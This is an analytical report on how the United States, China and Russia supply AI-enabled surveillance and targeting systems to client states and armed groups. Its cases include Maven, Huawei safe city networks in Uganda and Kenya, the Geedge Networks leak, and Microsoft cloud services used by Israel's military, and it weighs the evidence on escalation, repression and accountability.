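# AI surveillance and targeting technology supplied by great powers to client states

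## What is transferred, and how much control the supplier keeps

Governments and armed groups that cannot build advanced surveillance or targeting systems often get them from countries that can. Chinese companies have sold foreign governments whole networks of police cameras. American companies have rented computing power and software to Israel's military, and the American government has passed Ukraine data on Russian targets. Chinese-made drones have reached a paramilitary force in Sudan, Pakistan had Chinese help when it fought India in May 2025, and officials and journalists have described Russian and Chinese help to Iran. Some of this technology uses artificial intelligence (AI), and some is only called AI. Where AI is used, it is nearly always machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from examples, such as thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, instead of following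 rules that a programmer wrote.

### Great powers, clients and transfers

The great powers discussed here are the United States, China and Russia. Each acts through its state and through companies on its territory, and the two do not always coordinate. For example, a camera maker may sell abroad purely for profit, and its government may intervene only afterwards, to encourage or stop the trade.

A *client* is a government or armed group that relies on an outside supplier for a capability it cannot produce itself. In older usage, a client state is subordinate to a stronger state in its politics, economy and defence, and this is the meaning leaders hear. In Jerusalem in October 2025, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told reporters that the idea that Israel is an American client was "hogwash" (Berman 2025, *Netanyahu rejects idea Israel is a US client state*). Beside him, the American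 vice president, JD Vance, said Washington did not want a "vassal state" (Michigan Public 2025).

Ukrainians have debated a similar question for longer. Dubovyk's *Is Ukraine a "Client State" of the United States?* (2017) appeared five years before Russia's full-scale invasion. *Ukraine's Foreign Policy Role Conceptions* traces how Ukraine's image of itself as an independent actor has strengthened under Russian pressure, and King's College London's *Is the war in Ukraine a proxy conflict?* rejects the related label "proxy war" because the term denies Ukrainians agency.

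These objections are strong against the older meaning but much weaker against the narrow one. Ukraine depends on American satellites for some of its targeting but designs its own attack drones. A state that depends on a supplier for one capability does not necessarily take orders from it, and can even have leverage over it. *Client States* (Farley, 2010) describes a school of thought, associated above all with Hans Morgenthau, which held that clients have outsized influence over their patrons because they can threaten to change sides.

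A *transfer* is any way of handing over a capability, such as shipping drones, granting a login to a foreign data centre, or providing the training that usually comes with either.

### From sensor to strike

Armies call the steps from noticing something to destroying it the kill chain. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* gives the American sequence as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), covers most of these steps in separate sections. The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg. Five simpler steps are enough to follow the cases: collect, identify, decide, strike and assess.

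Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, is the best-documented example. The American data company Palantir builds it, and NATO allies also use it. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes in detail how it works.

Satellites, drones, radars, phone taps and street cameras **collect** the raw data. In 2024 the version of Maven at the American command for the Middle East drew on 179 sources. Collecting the data takes little AI, but armies want AI for the later steps because there is so much data. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images.

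**Identify.** Machine learning is used most at this step. In Maven, computer-vision models find vehicles or other objects in live video and draw a yellow box around them, and a person confirms or rejects the label. Other software translates intercepted calls or matches a face to a name. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how Israel's Lavender system goes further, combining phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person and flagging those with the highest scores for possible lethal action.

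At the decision stage, a person chooses whether to attack and with what. Maven ranks the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user picks one and orders the strike. Software like this, which sorts data and proposes or ranks targets while people formally decide, is called a *targeting support system*.

How much the formal decision matters is disputed. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the fusing and analysis of data often determine why one target is hit rather than another, so a person who only gives final approval enters the process late. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, describes a fictional but plausible case. An analyst receives a machine translation of an intercepted text message, with no interpreter on duty to check it. The software scores the sender seven out of ten for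 likely membership of the enemy army, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, looks at part of it and gives an approval that formally counts as a human decision.

Witnesses made much the same point to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but that phrase still lacks a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive that contains the phrase. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares the American wording with British and NATO formulas, which also depend on the word "appropriate".

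**Strike.** Once a person approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and firing orders to artillery units by itself (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). AI can also be built into the weapon. With "last mile" guidance, a drone's own software steers it onto the target after jamming has broken the link to the pilot. Wood and colleagues give the example of TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer that sells such a module. A person makes the decision before the drone loses contact, and nobody can change it afterwards.

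**Assess.** The same sensors then show what the strike did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that software such as Maven already supports this step and that language models could speed it up. If an army assesses its strikes badly, it and its supplier may never learn that it hit the wrong building.

The gain in speed is well documented. Using Maven, about 20 people in an American corps matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The software also helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. There is much less evidence on accuracy. CSIS argues that faster decisions need not be less rigorous, but its figures measure productivity. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's AI had reduced harm or made targeting more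 accurate.

A client does not have to buy the whole chain. It may have guns but no satellites, or plenty of intercepted calls but nowhere to store them. An outside supplier then provides the missing step and the client does the rest, so the people who supply the data and the people who fire may never discuss the target. In police work the chain is shorter and ends in a file or an arrest.

### Five forms of transfer

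A supplier's control after delivery depends heavily on what it delivered. The table shows how much control the supplier usually keeps with each form of transfer, inferred from how that form works. A contract or a technical lock can change this.

| Form | What the supplier sees afterwards | Whether it can cut the client off | How easily the client can pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, such as drones or cameras | Little, unless it inspects or the device reports back | Only slowly, by withholding parts, ammunition and updates | Easily; a promise is often the only barrier |
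| Software or cloud service | Accounts and volume of use, often not the content | At once for a cloud service; poorly for software on the client's own machines | Access is hard to share, results are easy |
| Intelligence feed | What it sent, and only sometimes what followed | At once | Easily, though much of it soon goes stale |
| Images published for anyone | Almost nothing | Only by ceasing to publish | No need, since everyone has them |
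| Production know-how | Little | Hardly at all, except through imported parts | Easily, once the client has trained staff |

Equipment is the oldest form of transfer and the hardest to supervise. The seller can ask for an *end-use condition*, a promise about who will use the item, where and how, and can forbid *re-export*, which means passing the item to a third party. Both depend on the buyer's good faith or on inspections, and a drone small enough to fit in a truck can cross a border without its maker knowing.

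A *cut-off* is the supplier's power to stop a service, feed or update after delivery. Cloud services make this easy because the provider owns the machines and can shut off a customer's access remotely, as Microsoft did with some of the services used by Israel's Unit 8200. The provider may not know how the customer uses the service, however, because it can measure how much storage a ministry rents without reading what is in it. Suppliers have less power over installed software. Palantir's Titan, a truck that carries its own targeting computers, works without a cloud connection, so a supplier that sold such a truck abroad would have no remote account to close.

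Dependence on a supplier limits customers even when the supplier doesn't cut them off. The language functions in Maven ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. After Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in 2026 over limits on Claude's use, President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, conceded that the department had relied on a single vendor and could not simply switch to other models, because each takes a long time to integrate into classified networks. A small state that rents its whole system is likely to be in a weaker position than the Pentagon, which is the world's richest military customer and still needs months to replace one component.

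An intelligence feed gives the supplier the finest control, because its own staff or software releases every item. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software that filters and edits information according to who will receive it. Maven has a feature that applies foreign disclosure rules and sends partners whatever those rules allow. A supplier can therefore restrict a feed without ending it, for example by omitting everything beyond a certain line on the map. It can also stop the feed altogether, as the United States did to Ukraine for some days in March 2025. Information the client already has stays useful until the target moves, which can be minutes for a truck or years for a fixed target such as a bridge.

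Publishing satellite images barely counts as a transfer in the ordinary sense. A company that posts pictures of an air base has no customer to supervise and can truthfully say it gave them to nobody in particular, but an army at war with the base's owner still benefits from them.

A supplier of production know-how has the most influence before delivery and almost none afterwards, whereas the reverse is true of a feed. The Geran-2 attack drone is a clear example, although in this case the great power was the recipient. Its design came from Iran, and Russia now builds it in large numbers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists it among Russia's military systems, with a Russian developer.

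### Entrapment and abandonment

A supplier that can cut off a client must also be willing to, and each cutoff has drawbacks for the supplier. Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes a tension between two fears that allies have about each other. *Entrapment* means being drawn into an ally's conflict in which one has little or no stake. *Abandonment* means that an ally leaves or withholds support when it matters.

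Suppose a large state, Norland, sends a small one, Sudmark, the positions of enemy radars every morning. Sudmark's strikes start to succeed, and its generals aim deeper into enemy territory. Eventually they hit a radar that the enemy relies on for warning of nuclear attack, and the enemy threatens Norland's bases. Norland's ministers fear entrapment, so they stop sending the positions of any targets beyond the border. Sudmark's generals, fearing abandonment, look for a second supplier and consider launching one large attack before their data goes out of date.

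Norland has lowered one risk by raising the other, and this trade-off is central to the dilemma. According to the summary of research in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026), stronger allies usually worry more about entrapment and weaker ones about abandonment, because the weaker have fewer places to turn. The paper adds that strong states can generally refuse a war they do not want, so entrapment is often their greater worry only because they have so little fear of abandonment. Weak states can fear entrapment too. In the late 1950s Japan, which hosted American bases, worried that it would be pulled into an American conflict with the Soviet Union or China.

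The theory concerns allies, but many clients have no treaty with their supplier. That probably reduces the risk of entrapment, since a company that sells cameras has no duty to defend the buyer. The risk of abandonment may be greater for the same reason.

### Three questions with observable answers

Three questions about the supply of AI surveillance and targeting technology to client states can be checked case by case. They are narrower than the general claims that debate tends to rely on, such as that this supply fuels wars or that nobody is ever held responsible for the damage.

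*Escalation* is growth in a conflict's intensity, area or number of participants. Signs of it are heavier or wider fighting, or a new state joining, after the supply began. These signs do not show that the supply caused the escalation, because fighting also grows when one side is losing or the weather improves. For the supply to be the cause, the timing has to fit, and it helps to know what the client could have done without the outside help.

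The observable signs of accountability are an investigation, a halt to the supply, compensation or a trial. Any of these can happen or not, whatever the legal tests for complicity turn out to require. Outsiders can't see an unpublished investigation, so the apparent absence of one is only limited evidence that none took place.

A supplier's *safety commitment*, a public promise to limit how AI is used in war or surveillance, is credible if the supplier kept it when doing so required a sacrifice. A company's refusal of a contract it did not want is very weak evidence of this. Stronger evidence is a company giving up revenue or a state withholding data from a partner that is losing ground.

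### Three grades of evidence for "AI-enabled"

Answering all three questions requires knowing what the technology was, which is hard to tell from the label "AI". Wood and colleagues complain that people apply it to virtually any system that processes data or automates a complex task. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a stricter test for weapons: machine learning must be necessary for the system to function, and it must contribute to targeting or the use of force. The first condition also suits police camera networks, which have to recognise faces or number plates. A weapon can be autonomous and still fail this test. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the 1980s, finds and attacks radars by itself using simple tracking functions.

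Evidence that a system uses AI falls into three grades. The claim is *documented* when technical material, an official demonstration or an examination of the device shows that machine learning performs a particular task. It is *reported* when journalists or researchers rely on insiders or on papers that outsiders cannot check. It is only *asserted* when someone uses the AI label without showing which function learns from data. A news story that repeats a company's brochure is still only an assertion, and Wood and colleagues note that coverage of Palantir often echoes its marketing without scrutiny.

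Each grade applies to one function, so a system can have several. Maven's marking of objects in video is documented, because the Pentagon has demonstrated it in public. Claude's role in the strikes on Iran is reported. Lavender's scoring of people is also reported, since most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, "reportedly" has AI targeting. Titan's grade is near the bottom because Palantir advertises it as AI-enabled but little else about how it works is public.

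Even a documented function may work badly. The South Korean firm Hanwha has said its Cheongeom anti-tank missile recognises targets with a model trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculated that this is about four to nine hours of footage.

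## Chinese safe city systems sold to foreign governments

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells cities a package called Safe City, which consists of street cameras, software that recognises faces and number plates in the footage, and a command centre where police officers watch the results. ZTE, a Chinese competitor, has used the name Smart City for its own projects (Gagliardone, *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, 2020), and people now use both names for the whole trade.

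A safe city system uses software to combine video from street cameras with other data. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, counts a city as a buyer only if it has such a platform, which also draws on criminal records and other government databases. A city that only buys cameras from the Chinese supplier Hikvision does not qualify. Huawei's options also include crowd monitoring, abandoned object detection and social media monitoring, according to CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*. An agreement may cover anything from a single private development to an entire country.

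Several companies often work on one project, with one providing the core platform and others adding cameras or recognition software. Greitens mentions cities that combine Chinese and Western layers. A claim that a city "has Huawei facial recognition" may therefore be wrong about the company, the function or both.

### How a camera image becomes a police alert

In a typical facial recognition system, one machine learning model finds the faces in each video frame and cuts them out. A second model turns each face into a list of a few hundred numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software compares the new list with the list for each person on a watchlist and calculates a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold, the operator sees the two pictures side by side and decides whether to send a patrol.

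The match threshold matters a great deal because almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist. Suppose that cameras scan 100,000 faces a day, that ten belong to wanted people, and that the software finds nine of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, there will be about 100 false alerts and nine true ones, so roughly 8 per cent of alerts will be correct. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more of the wanted people. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts, because each added name is another person a passer-by might resemble.

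Number plates are easier to check because the software reads the characters and looks them up in a database, which either contains the plate or doesn't. The lookup has little value until the police connect the cameras to a register of owners, so plans to link databases often matter more than the number of cameras.

Police can also search past records. If the system has stored the faces or license plates its cameras recorded last month, an officer can enter a person's picture and get a list of places and times. No patrol has to be waiting, and the person does not know about the search. This kind of search works equally well for investigating a robbery or a demonstration.

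### How the loans tie the buyer to a contractor

Many governments cannot pay for such a system from one year's budget, and Chinese lenders offer to cover most of the price. In November 2018, during a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, the Philippine government agreed to a network of 12,000 cameras. According to Greitens, the project would cost 20.31 billion pesos, close to $400 million, and the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) would lend 19.11 billion of it, or 94 per cent. The agreement named Huawei and China International Telecommunication and Construction Corporation as the builders and set targets of cutting crime by 15 per cent and improving response time by 25 per cent.

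The loans that finance these systems are "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services", according to a 2026 study quoted in Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). A finance ministry that wants the cheap loan can't use it to hire a Korean or German company, and without competing bids it has little basis for judging whether the price is fair. Jili's *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short* (2026) describes this in Kenya, where hurried loan arrangements let the government install Huawei's system quickly but weakened competition and transparency.

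Buyers remain tied to the vendor after they have spent the loan. Wairagala Wakabi, who heads the East African digital rights group CIPESA, told CIVICUS in *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* that they come to depend on the vendor for maintenance, management and upgrades. CSIS describes buyers as "locked-in" because replacing the whole system is expensive.

### Uganda

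Uganda also bought its camera system from Huawei, but with a loan from a British bank. The government planned to borrow $104 million of the project's $126.2 million cost from Standard Chartered, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras*. Parliament approved the loan in April 2019 despite a parliamentary committee's warning that it was too expensive, as PML Daily reported in *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019). A Chinese contractor can evidently win without a Chinese state loan. The contract is secret, so it is hard to establish how Huawei won it. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*, based on work by its Ugandan partner Unwanted Witness, questions whether the police followed procurement law.

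Uganda's government said the cameras were meant to fight crime. Gunmen had killed several prominent Muslim clerics over the years, a senior police officer, Felix Kaweesi, in 2017, and later a former member of parliament and a former district police commander. President Yoweri Museveni ordered the cameras in response. By April 2019 contractors had installed 1,756 of a planned 3,233, but 446 of those, about a quarter, were not yet connected. When Museveni opened the first phase late that year, the Kampala area had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators.

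A police spokesman, Fred Enanga, said in 2019 that the cameras already used "facial recognition and artificial intelligence" (The Irish Times, *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*). On the scale set out earlier, that is an assertion. Privacy International reports that the second phase, which began in early 2020, had 20 facial recognition cameras connected to 107 monitoring centres. That would be a very small share of the network, but facial recognition could cover more cameras, since the software can also run on a central server and process video from any camera that is sharp enough. The police also planned to connect the system to the tax authority, the national identity register and the immigration office. This needs no machine learning, and it would tell an operator far more about a passer-by than a face match alone.

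The most serious accusation against Huawei in Uganda concerns phone and internet surveillance rather than cameras. The Wall Street Journal (August 2019) reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting encrypted messages and using phone data to track their movements. Its sources were senior security officials who worked with the technicians. In Uganda the target was Robert Kyagulanyi, the musician and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine. Huawei engineers helped the authorities get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts, according to DW's summary of the Journal's report, *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). The police then arrested him and dozens of supporters.

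Huawei called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and pointed to its code of conduct, which forbids employees to compromise the data or privacy of customers and users, as BusinessLIVE reported in *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Both governments also denied the story, according to SecurityWeek. Huawei and the governments had an obvious interest in denying it, while the accusation rests largely on officials whom readers cannot question. The evidence on Zambia is firmer because, months before the investigation, the ruling party had boasted on Facebook that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down bloggers critical of the government, as The China Project noted in *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019). The party could have exaggerated, but it had no reason to invent foreign help that would embarrass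 it.

The Journal found no evidence that the staff were spying for Beijing. If the story is right, the technicians were doing a favour for a customer by supplying skilled labour. Camera networks make such favours easier because the supplier's engineers work alongside the police for years. The second phase of the camera network still went ahead a few months after the article appeared.

Uganda has continued to expand its surveillance. In January 2025 the government introduced digital number plates for private vehicles, which are supposed to allow live location tracking, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026). A Russian company, Joint Stock Global Security, supplied them in a $257 million deal. Wakabi says the authorities use AI surveillance, including facial recognition, to identify activists and protesters, even after a protest has ended. This is the backward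 search described above and the most direct claim about the cameras themselves. But Wakabi is a campaigner as well as a researcher, and the interview gives no individual cases. Unwanted Witness went further in 2025, tracing mass arrests before and after the 2021 election to the 2018 hacking of Kyagulanyi's accounts, as Kisakye reported in Uganda's *Observer*. One hack three years earlier can hardly explain arrests on that scale, especially as the police already knew who the opposition's leaders were.

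Before the election of 15 January 2026, the Ugandan authorities detained hundreds of opposition supporters and blocked the internet, according to DW. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) described "widespread repression and intimidation" in *Repression and impunity impacting right to participation in leadup to elections* (2026). Neither source mentions a role for the cameras. The cameras may well have helped to pick out individuals, but Museveni's government had been repressing opponents long before Huawei arrived, and it didn't need cameras to detain hundreds of people or order telephone companies to block the internet.

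In October 2026, two ministers praised the network before a parliamentary committee for its help against crime, as Kimathi reported in *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (2026). Four months earlier, security forces had arrested more than 2,300 people in two weeks after kidnappings, robberies and murders in and around Kampala alarmed residents, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026). Nobody has published a comparison that would show whether crime would have been worse without the cameras.

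### Kenya and the buyers that argued in public

Kenya is a better test of the crime argument because Huawei made a claim there that outsiders could check. In 2013, gunmen from the Somali group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people in Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall, and the government wanted to be seen to act. According to EPIC's *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, China Eximbank financed a Huawei system that in 2014 connected 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic devices to a national command centre serving 195 police stations.

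Huawei then announced that crime in the areas covered had fallen by 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015. CSIS compared this with Kenyan police figures, which recorded a smaller decrease in Nairobi and a slight increase in Mombasa, the other city with the equipment. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. Police figures are imperfect, as people may report more crimes when they expect a response, but Huawei's number is still very hard to reconcile with them. In another presentation, Huawei credited its system with raising "citizen satisfaction" from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent in an unnamed city.

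Elsewhere the debate was public, and often concerned China more than the local police. Philippine legislators worried that Chinese law could oblige Huawei to hand over data, and the interior secretary answered that Filipinos would manage all of it. In Malta, citizens objected to facial recognition and American officials warned that the data might end up in Beijing. The project's director then promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access, even for technical support, and that the data would stay in Malta. In Serbia, where Huawei supplied the capital, Belgrade, civil society groups challenged the interior ministry over whether the cameras complied with Serbian data protection law. Greitens reports all three disputes.

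The Maltese promise addressed the American concern but did little about the citizens' objection, because a police force can misuse a database that never leaves the country. The Serbian challenge addressed that problem because it concerned what Serbia's own officials were allowed to do.

### Who buys

Case studies can't show whether Uganda or Kenya is typical, so several researchers have counted. Their totals differ largely because they count different things.

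| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Agreements with Huawei, including non-binding ones | To September 2019 | 73 agreements in 52 countries |
| Greitens | Countries with a Chinese police platform from any company | 2008–2019 | At least 80 countries |
| Beraja and colleagues | Announced sales of surveillance AI by companies of any country | 2008–2021 | 1,636 deals, 250 of them Chinese |
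| Institute of Development Studies | Spending on "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries | To 2026 | At least $2 billion |

Huawei claimed in its annual report for 2018 that its safe city systems served 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. The company has a reason to exaggerate, and Greitens supposes that the true number is between Huawei's figure and those of outside researchers.

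CSIS found that 71 per cent of the agreements were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". The share in middle-income countries was also 71 per cent, so the pattern may partly reflect which countries can afford a camera network but not the most expensive one.

Greitens sorts the explanations for adoption into "push", where Beijing promotes the technology for strategic reasons, and "pull", where buyers want it for reasons of their own. Her data support both, since countries that matter strategically to China are more likely to adopt a platform, and so are countries with high crime rates. A country's level of democracy had little to do with adoption, and the buyers include France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia.

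Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict her in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the bibliography of an earlier survey by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched the websites and press coverage of surveillance companies. Software picked out possible deals, and research assistants checked them. For the 100 largest economies, they compared each country's trade in surveillance AI with its trade in other advanced products, such as robots and drones. China was 22 percentage points likelier to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for its sales of other advanced technology to the same countries. They found no such difference in American exports.

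The two results are compatible. China's deals are split almost equally by number between mature democracies and other countries, which is close to what Greitens found. But autocracies and weak democracies are on average poorer and import less of other kinds of advanced technology, so an equal share of surveillance AI is more than one would expect. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, 18.2 deals per country against 8.5, but bought more of it from suppliers outside China.

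Beraja and colleagues also tested whether Chinese money explains the pattern, and found that countries that received more Chinese aid, including official loans, were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Loans like the Philippine one may therefore determine who builds a system, and how fast, for governments that already wanted one. Part of China's advantage comes from domestic police contracts, which give companies large amounts of street video they can use to train their software. In earlier work, the same economists found that companies with such contracts became more likely to export.

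All the counts depend on what companies and governments announce, and an agreement may never lead to a working system. Only about 5 per cent of the deals in the trade data include a price.

### Whether repression follows

The closest evidence on what these purchases do comes from Beraja and colleagues, who studied the timing of deals. In autocracies and weak democracies, a Chinese surveillance AI deal was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely in a year when political unrest was one standard deviation above normal. The chance was no higher before the unrest, and it fell back afterwards. They found no such rise for other advanced Chinese products, for American surveillance AI, or in mature democracies, but imports of Chinese weapons followed the same pattern.

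This is fairly good evidence about motive, and it suggests that some governments buy when they feel threatened by their own citizens. However, the estimate is only on the edge of statistical significance, and the measure of unrest is broad. It comes from automated counts of news events, which include demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

The evidence on consequences is weaker. The quality of elections declined in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. They think it at least as likely that the purchases and the decline both came from a government's decision to tighten control. Their own data also support caution, because elections got worse by about the same amount, though with more uncertainty, where governments bought from American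 companies during unrest. They report that 5 of 23 countries with few purchases of Chinese surveillance AI became consolidated democracies, against 1 of 21 with many, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The newest large study, by Britain's Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, examines eleven countries in more depth. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million (IPS, *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*, 2026). Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent some $350 per inhabitant, against roughly $2 in Nigeria. The study's total of $2 billion is a minimum, because the researchers had no figures for two countries and incomplete accounts for the other nine.

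Researchers who studied eleven countries that bought the systems found no compelling evidence that they had reduced terrorism or serious crime, and some of the patterns they describe are hard to explain by crime. In Mozambique, research suggested that cameras stood where the opposition was strong. Zambia and Senegal bought systems although, in the researchers' view, they had no terrorist threat or serious crime problem. The study can show that a system is open to abuse and that people fear it, but not whether buying it increased repression, because it has no comparison group of countries that didn't buy. A better test would compare arrests of activists and ordinary crime between cities that got cameras early and cities that got them years later. Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on effects outside China was "thin to nonexistent", which is still true of effects on repression.

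### The Geedge Networks leak

Vendors' contracts are usually secret, and so is how much access they keep after a sale. In September 2025, however, journalists and researchers published findings from more than 100,000 leaked internal files of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company linked to Fang Binxing, an architect of China's national internet censorship system. Geedge sells governments equipment that sits in internet providers' data centres and can inspect, block and record a country's traffic. Its customers included Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

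The leaked files show that Geedge staff kept handling support requests and adjusting systems for foreign customers. Researchers at InterSecLab, a digital forensics group that analysed the files, concluded that this work gave the company access to data from the customers' networks. A government that buys such a system to watch its own citizens may therefore let a foreign company watch them too. The leak concerns internet filtering, so it is only indirect evidence about safe city systems, which need similar long-term technical support.

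Very little of Geedge's product is AI. Its main tool, deep packet inspection, compares the data passing through a network with rules and signatures, such as a list of forbidden sites. Machine learning has a supporting role, helping to estimate from patterns in encrypted traffic whether somebody is using a tool to get around the censorship. The product as a whole would not count as AI-enabled under the test used earlier, which requires machine learning to be necessary for the system to function. It can still affect a country's political life more than a few facial recognition cameras, because it reaches everyone who goes online.

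### Local demand, crime and other sellers

Jili argues that governments buy Chinese safe city systems because they face crime or terrorism with weak police forces and little money, and because cameras are visible proof that they are acting. Kenya after Westgate and Uganda after the shootings both fit this explanation well. Jili therefore objects to much American criticism, which describes the trade as China exporting its own form of government. But Jili accepts that a government can buy the cameras on legitimate grounds and then use them to watch protests. Greitens similarly argues that a system may improve public safety in general and also help to repress a particular group.

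Jili also argues that many governments see American warnings as geopolitically motivated because Western companies and agencies are part of the same industry. The best-known example is Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. In the trade data, American companies made 215 of the surveillance AI deals, not far behind China's 250. In smart city deals alone, German companies came second with 124, against 158 for Chinese ones. IBM has had smart city projects in three Philippine cities. Even Geedge's installation in Pakistan relied partly on American and French components, according to Amnesty International. American cloud companies have supplied Israeli military surveillance of Palestinians.

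Of the 23 American companies in the data of Beraja and colleagues, three have announced restrictions on selling this technology: IBM by type of regime, Microsoft for police departments and Google for all governments. These restrictions do not explain why American exports lean less towards autocracies, because the difference existed before Microsoft announced the first of them in 2018. The balance is less even in Africa than worldwide. Companies from South Korea, Israel and the United States also sell there, but the Institute of Development Studies found that Chinese companies supply and finance the vast majority of the systems.

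## American cloud services and Israeli surveillance of Palestinians

Unlike Uganda, which bought a finished surveillance system from abroad, Israel writes its own surveillance and targeting software. It has mainly rented general-purpose services, such as storage, computing power and machine translation, from American companies. Its demand for these services rose steeply after 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 250 hostages. The war that followed had killed over 67,000 Palestinians in Gaza by October 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025). Journalists have since used leaked records to trace part of what the Israeli military did with the rented services.

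Most of those records concern Microsoft and its cloud platform, Azure. Microsoft is also the only one of the three big American cloud companies that has publicly cut off services to part of the Israeli military.

### The first reports and Microsoft's answer

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, published the first detailed account, *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, in January 2025. It worked with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and The Guardian, using commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Dozens of army units had bought Microsoft's Azure cloud services, including Ofek, the air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry used in the first year of the war, and GPT-4, a language model from Microsoft's partner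 OpenAI, made up about a quarter. The ministry also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support.

A month later, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the attack. +972 Magazine had put the increase at 64 times. The two investigations probably used different baselines, both of them low because the army had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023. The storage figures are more informative. The data that the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, about 350 times the storage that AP estimates the books in the Library of Congress would need.

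Microsoft (2025) responded in May 2025 that it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company confirmed that it sold Israel's defense ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It also said it had given limited emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after the October 7, 2023 attack, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft said it could not see how customers used software on their own machines or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. The first gap was probably large, since about a third of the purchases in the leaked records were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet.

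### How a phone call became searchable

On 6 August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had been storing intelligence with Microsoft. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence, and on leaked Microsoft documents. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Engineers from both sides then worked together daily to build it.

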